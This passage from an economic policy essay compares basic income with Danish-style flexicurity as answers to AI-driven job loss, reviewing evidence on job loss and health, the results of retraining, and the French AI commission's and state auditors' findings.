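It is hard to judge how close AI is to that limit. On one 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time, and the systems have improved considerably since. This doesn't mean β is one half, because the benchmark's tasks were defined in advance, and a job also includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with people and, often, being physically present. But Aghion and his co-authors wrote their chapter before ChatGPT, when they could treat near-complete automation of office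 work as a distant case. A government designing a retraining system today has to allow for it happening within the working lives of the people it retrains.

Even the optimistic simulation is limited reassurance for a displaced worker. Like the 1992 model, it has no unemployment, and it assumes anyone can do any remaining task. If two thirds of national income goes to labor because surgeons and nurses are scarce, a 50-year-old bookkeeper benefits only by qualifying for such work or for other work that they pay for.

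### Basic income instead

The main argument for a universal basic income in an age of AI is that it makes less sense to pay people on condition that they look for work if there may not be enough jobs. Aghion's opposition to a basic income has to be inferred from what he recommends instead, a benefit for people between jobs that requires them to search for work. His support for Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French presidential campaign also suggests opposition, but only weakly, because people can back a candidate without agreeing with every policy. Macron proposed neither a basic income nor a robot tax, while the Socialist candidate, Benoît Hamon, proposed both.

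In a hypothetical country with 10 million adults, 7 million of them in the labor force, a basic income of €1,000 a month for every adult would cost €120 billion a year. A Danish-style system that paid unemployed people €2,000 a month and spent €10,000 a year on training and job search for each of them would cost €34,000 a year per unemployed person.

| | Flexicurity | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
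| Who receives it | Insured workers who lose their jobs | Everyone |
| How much | A share of the old wage, up to a ceiling | The same amount for all |
| Conditions | Job search, training, accepting suitable work | None |
| How long | Two years in Denmark | For life |
| Yearly cost at 5% unemployment | €12 billion | €120 billion |
| Yearly cost at 20% unemployment | €48 billion | €120 billion |

Flexicurity would cost as much as the basic income only if unemployment reached about 50%. It also pays each displaced worker twice as much in this example, because it does not pay people who still have their jobs. These gross figures overstate the gap, since a government would recover part of a basic income by taxing better-off recipients and could drop some existing benefits. The tax rates needed to collect €120 billion would still be high.

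Advocates of basic income can point out that it reaches people whom flexicurity misses, such as the worker who never joined an insurance fund, the young person whom no firm has hired, and the bookkeeper whose two years of benefits have run out. It also pays people who want to retrain before they lose their jobs. And it does not penalize taking work, because recipients keep it on top of their wages, whereas an unemployed Dane who accepts a job gives up the unemployment benefit.

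Finland tested part of this argument in 2017 and 2018. The government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found work and receive without looking for it. In the second year, they worked about six days more than a comparison group. A change in the country's benefit rules that year makes the gain difficult to interpret, but the experiment gives little support to the fear that people stop looking for work as soon as the state no longer requires it. The payment was also temporary and went only to unemployed people, so the experiment could not show how a lifelong payment would affect people who already have jobs, or the taxes they would pay.

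The case for basic income becomes much stronger near full automation, because in the task model the economy is rich enough to replace wages by the time they collapse. In the last row of the model's table, wages are about a quarter of their original level, but total output is about 25 times higher. Taxing away a tenth of that output and dividing it equally among the workers would give each about two and a half times the original wage, assuming that the tax did not reduce investment. Retraining would achieve very little in such an economy, since the few remaining tasks already have more workers than necessary.

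It is less clear whether transfers are affordable before then. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) examines this question with a similar model in which AI automates only a fixed share of tasks and no new ones appear. The remaining human work is a bottleneck that limits how much richer the economy can become, but it also keeps labor valuable, so people need the transfer less.

A government that introduced a basic income now would also have to decide whom to tax. If it relied on taxing capital, it would face a version of Aghion's objection to the robot tax, because investors can move their money to countries that tax it less. Otherwise, most of the money would have to come from taxes on wages.

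## Evidence on flexicurity and retraining, and the French commission's proposals

Even if AI leaves enough jobs to move to, flexicurity has to get people into them without lasting harm. Aghion believes Denmark has managed this, citing a study that found that Danes who lost their jobs stayed as healthy as those who kept theirs. Other economists have used Danish records and found that job loss led to more deaths and more opioid use. Fairly good evidence supports retraining, but its benefits take years to appear and older workers gain less.

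### Job loss and health in Denmark

The study is by Alexandra Roulet, Aghion's colleague at INSEAD. She writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Unemployment Doesn’t Have to Be So Damaging* that she followed about 25,000 workers who lost their jobs when businesses closed between 2001 and 2006. She compared them with workers of the same age, gender, occupation, wage and employment history whose workplaces stayed open. When a whole workplace closes, healthy and unhealthy people lose their jobs together, so poor health is unlikely to have caused the job loss. The health of the two groups had followed parallel trends for five years before the closures.

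After losing their jobs, the workers were not significantly more likely to buy antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills. They did not see their doctors more often or need more hospital care, including for cardiovascular problems, and their mortality did not rise significantly. Aghion presented these results in San Francisco as evidence for the Danish model.

Aghion did not mention what happened to the displaced workers' careers, which the Danish system protected much less well than their health. Their household income after taxes and benefits fell by only 6% in the first year. But five years later, they were twice as likely to have left the labor force as workers who had not been displaced, and their gross earnings were 12% lower. They could draw unemployment benefits for up to four years, twice as long as Danes can now, so the study tested a more generous system than the one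 Aghion recommends.

Roulet (2018) could rule out effects of about 2% on most health outcomes, but only effects of about 15% on mortality, so job loss might have raised the death rate by 10% without her detecting it.

### A Danish study that found more deaths

*Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen 2011, working paper; the 2012 published version reached the same conclusions) followed 33,070 Danish men who lost their jobs in plant closures between 1986 and 2002. The men had worked full-time and had steady employment records. Compared with similar men at plants that stayed open, their risk of death was 84% higher in the year they lost their jobs, 36% higher over the first four years and 10% higher over twenty years. Suicide attempts, alcohol-related disease and mental illness also increased. Cancer did not, which is consistent with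 job loss causing the other increases, since unemployment should not cause cancer within a few years.

An increase of 36% is far more than the 15% that Roulet could rule out, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. One likely reason is the state of the economy. Many of the closures that Browning and Heinesen studied happened during the Danish recession of 1986 to 1992, and about a third of the men in their study had lost their jobs by 1990. They also found larger effects on mortality where local unemployment was high. The workers Roulet studied lost their jobs in the 2000s, when work was easier to find.

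Another reason may be that Roulet's sample included women. In a Finnish study, *In Sickness and in Health*, Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues found 110 additional deaths for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, 40% of them among the men's partners. They found no such effect when women lost their jobs. If Danish women are similar, including them would make the average effect smaller.

Denmark also changed its policy in 1994, when it began to require unemployed people to take part in training and job-search programs. Many of the men in the older study therefore lost their jobs before flexicurity existed in its current form. A supporter of Aghion's plan could argue that the programs made the difference. If so, the longer benefits of the time did not protect these men on their own.

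The influence of local unemployment is the most worrying part of this evidence for AI. A bookkeeper who loses a job while other firms are hiring resembles the workers in Roulet's study. If AI removes most of a region's office jobs within a few years, the people affected will be more like the men who lost their jobs in the recession.

More recently, *The Effects of Layoffs on Opioid Use and Abuse* (Morthorst, Price and Thingholm, 2025) also found harm from mass layoffs in Denmark between 2000 and 2011. In the five years after a layoff, workers who lost their jobs used about 65% more opioids than they otherwise would have, and their spouses used 40% more. Few of these workers took opioids at all, and a layoff raised the share who did by only half a percentage point. Roulet found no increase in purchases of opioid painkillers, but Morthorst and colleagues point out that the effect they found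 was about twice as large in the second half of their period, which her study does not cover. They also left out workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, where one person's poor health might help cause the layoffs.

### The contrast with American "deaths of despair"

Aghion contrasts Denmark with the United States, where the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton documented rising deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease among middle-aged people without a college degree. Case and Deaton called these "deaths of despair". Aghion attributes them partly to the stress of losing a job and, with it, access to health care.

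But Case and Deaton described a trend in the death rate of a whole group, most of whom had not recently lost a job. The closest American equivalent to the Danish research is *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania. The men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, a range that includes the 84% increase among Danish men. The Pennsylvania men's annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher after twenty years, while most of the Danish increase came in the first decade. The Danish system may have helped men recover, but it does not seem to have prevented the initial rise in deaths.

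Denmark and the United States also differ in health policy. Danes keep their health insurance when they lose their jobs. Denmark has a lot of prescription opioids, but its drug-related deaths have barely changed in decades, which Morthorst and colleagues tentatively attribute to supervised drug consumption rooms, substitutes such as methadone and free treatment within 14 days. The effect of layoffs on opioid use also depended on the supply of drugs. It was essentially zero in the Danish municipalities where doctors prescribed the fewest opioids and more than twice the average where they prescribed the most. A country that copied Denmark's labor policy without its health policy could not expect the same results.

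Evidence from other European countries with generous benefits is mixed. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) estimates that a sudden firm closure raised older men's risk of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. Another Dutch study, *The short‐run effects of unexpected job loss on health* (2022), found that health did not immediately decline and that people had fewer headaches and less fatigue, perhaps because they had left stressful jobs.

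Two studies within single countries support Aghion's case for generous unemployment benefits better than his comparison of Denmark with the United States does, because comparisons within one country better isolate the effect of benefits. *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being* (2016), by Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Deaton and Roulet, compared American metropolitan areas. People reported lower well-being where firms destroyed more jobs, but the difference was smaller in states with more generous unemployment insurance. Among areas with the same unemployment rate, people were more satisfied where job turnover was higher. Aghion's theory predicts this because turnover also brings new jobs and growth. The study can't show that insurance protected people's well-being, since generous states may differ in other ways. But in Austria, Alexander Ahammer and Analisa Packham found that people who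 could draw unemployment benefits for longer received fewer opioid prescriptions.

### Whether retraining gets people into work

Benefits can keep people healthy while they look for work, but Aghion also expects the state to move them into new occupations. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of active labor-market programs in *What Works?* (2018). On average, the programs barely raised employment in the short run but had clearer benefits two to three years after they ended. In the longer run, training produced larger gains than job-search help. Its benefits take time to appear partly because people on a course have less time to look for work. A government that evaluates its training programs after six months may therefore abandon ones that would have succeeded.

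The best recent Danish evidence is even more encouraging. Danish job centers assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send many more of their clients to classroom training than others do. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen used this chance variation to estimate that classroom training raised employment by about 25% two years after the job loss. The gain came from people who completed the courses, many of whom had changed occupation. A simple comparison of trained and untrained people had missed this benefit, apparently because caseworkers sent people with worse prospects to the courses.

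Workers whose jobs were exposed to offshoring gained more from training than others did. They are probably the closest match to workers displaced by AI, since both need a new occupation and not just a new employer. But the Danish economy had jobs for them to move into. Where vacancies are scarce, some trained workers would take jobs that other applicants would have got.

Age is a bigger problem for Aghion's plan. Card, Kluve and Weber found smaller gains for older workers and young people than for others. This suggests that a 55-year-old secretary will need more help than the average trainee. It does not justify Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption, in their case for a temporary robot tax, that nobody can change occupation after starting work.

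Aghion recommends good schooling, because "at school you learn to learn". He suggested elderly care as one sector with plenty of room for new jobs. Evidence on injured Danish workers gives his view of schooling some support. Humlum, Munch and Pernille Plato studied people who could no longer do physical work after an accident, only some of whom had vocational qualifications that gave them access to bachelor's programs. Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, and those who retrained earned about 25% more than before the accident.

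Earlier education mattered for these workers partly because it satisfied an admission rule, which a government could relax without changing its schools. The workers also moved from physical jobs into office and professional ones. A bookkeeper displaced by AI might have to move the other way, into lower-paid care work, so the same increase in earnings is unlikely.

### What the French commission proposed

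The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) makes 25 recommendations, none of which cover dismissal rules, unemployment benefits or a robot tax. Flexicurity is Aghion's own proposal. The commission called support for retraining and continuing education "decisive" but allocated it very little of the proposed spending.

| Recommendation | Cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|
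| Study AI's effects on the number and quality of jobs | 5 |
| Negotiate the use of AI with workers | 0 |
| Continuing training for the workforce | 200 |
| AI training for creative professions | 20 |
| AI in higher education and secondary schools | 1,200 |
| European computer chips for AI | 7,700 |
| Whole plan, including the other recommendations | about 27,000 |

The first four items add up to €225 million, less than 1% of the plan.

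The commission put most emphasis on negotiation between employers and workers, which the French call social dialogue. Employees' representatives already have a right to information about new technology at work, but companies treat AI as a technical matter, and their IT and personnel departments often do not talk to each other. The commission wanted to train representatives to discuss AI, involve them repeatedly as firms try it out, and give them AI tools that explain labor law and company accounts. This could improve how firms use AI and perhaps prevent some layoffs, but it would do little for workers who have already left the firm.

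The commission proposed spending so little on continuing training because firms have an interest in training their own staff. The post office group La Poste, for example, set aside €500 million over five years for digital training, two and a half times what the commission proposed for the whole country. The commission therefore wanted the state mainly to map training needs, help people choose among the many courses and make sure jobseekers get trained.

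The argument holds for an accountant whose employer wants her to use AI, but not for one whose employer no longer needs her, because no firm gains by training its former staff to work elsewhere. Aghion has these displaced workers in mind when he praises Denmark, and the state would pay most of the cost of retraining them.

Freelancers could also fall outside both the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's measures and a Danish-style system, because they often have little or no unemployment insurance. The commission cited a study of an American platform on which freelancers, including experienced ones, got less work and earned less after ChatGPT appeared. It concluded that AI seemed more likely to displace freelancers than employees.

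The commission also thought AI could help people search for jobs. When Sweden's public job board recommended vacancies based on people's past searches, re-employment rose by about 0.6%. The commission estimated that a similar gain in France would put just over 12,000 jobseekers into work. It thought the larger benefit would be giving employment advisers more time to help people in other ways.

### What the state auditors found

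In November 2025, the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reviewed the government's AI strategy, which began in 2018, six years before the commission reported. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) praises progress in research and start-ups but sharply criticizes the government's record on training. The government had concentrated almost entirely on university courses in AI and had not prepared France for the changes AI would bring to other occupations. It was still behind in adapting both initial education and continuing training.

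For 2023 to 2025, the government planned to spend €1.1 billion on the strategy, a third less than it had first announced, and by the end of June 2025 it had used only 35% of that. The court's auditors blamed the slow start of most programs. They also found that the main program for training people in new skills had not paid enough attention to which skills employers needed. The commission had asked for studies of those needs, and the court called for more of them.

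In July 2025 the government announced a plan to train 15 million working people in AI by 2030. The plan is far more ambitious than anything the auditors found in the earlier phases, but it mainly aims to help businesses adopt AI, and learning to use a chatbot at work does not teach someone a new occupation.

The Cour des comptes cites an estimate by the Institut de l'entreprise, a French business think tank, and the consultancy McKinsey that AI will cause 1.2 to 1.7 million job moves in France by 2030. If the commission's €200 million for continuing training went only to the people making these moves, each would get €118 to €167. Employers would pay for some of the training, and France already funds courses for the unemployed, but the amount per person is tiny compared with the cost of learning a new occupation.

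French workers are also more worried than the commission's consultation suggested. Most of its 6,917 respondents did not fear that AI would eliminate or devalue their jobs, though the commission acknowledged that the sample was not fully representative. In a February 2025 survey that the auditors cite, 59% of people feared that AI threatened their jobs, and only 17% thought it would make their work easier and more interesting.

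### Obstacles in France

France would have trouble paying for a Danish-style system. Its public debt exceeds 110% of GDP, while Denmark's is around 30%. French GDP is roughly €3 trillion, so spending another 1% of it on training and job-search help would cost about €30 billion a year, six times the annual cost of the commission's whole plan. The government would recover some of that in taxes if people found work sooner, but the training studies suggest this would take several years.

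French schools are another weak point, especially if Aghion is right that people learn how to learn at school. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, French 15-year-olds scored 474 in mathematics, about the OECD average, while Danish pupils scored 489. The gap between rich and poor pupils was wider in France than in most OECD countries. Better schools would help, but not soon enough for people already working. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, French adults scored 255 in literacy, below the average of 260 and well below Denmark's 273. Retraining a 50-year-old bookkeeper has to build on what she learned at school more than thirty years ago.

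France has also made its unemployment benefits less generous. A 2021 reform lowered payments to many people who alternate between short contracts and unemployment, and a 2023 reform cut the maximum duration for most workers from 24 months to 18. French benefits still have a much higher ceiling than Danish ones and replace at least 57% of the previous gross wage up to that ceiling, although payments to the highest earners fall after six months. A well-paid accountant may therefore get a larger share of her wage in France than in Denmark, but for less time.

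The benefit cuts make it harder to persuade French workers to accept Aghion's bargain. In 2017 President Macron's government capped the damages that courts can award for unfair dismissal, which made firing less risky for employers. Workers have therefore lost some job protection as well as some benefits. A government that wanted them to accept still easier dismissal would probably have to improve benefits and retraining first, and fund both before any savings arrived.
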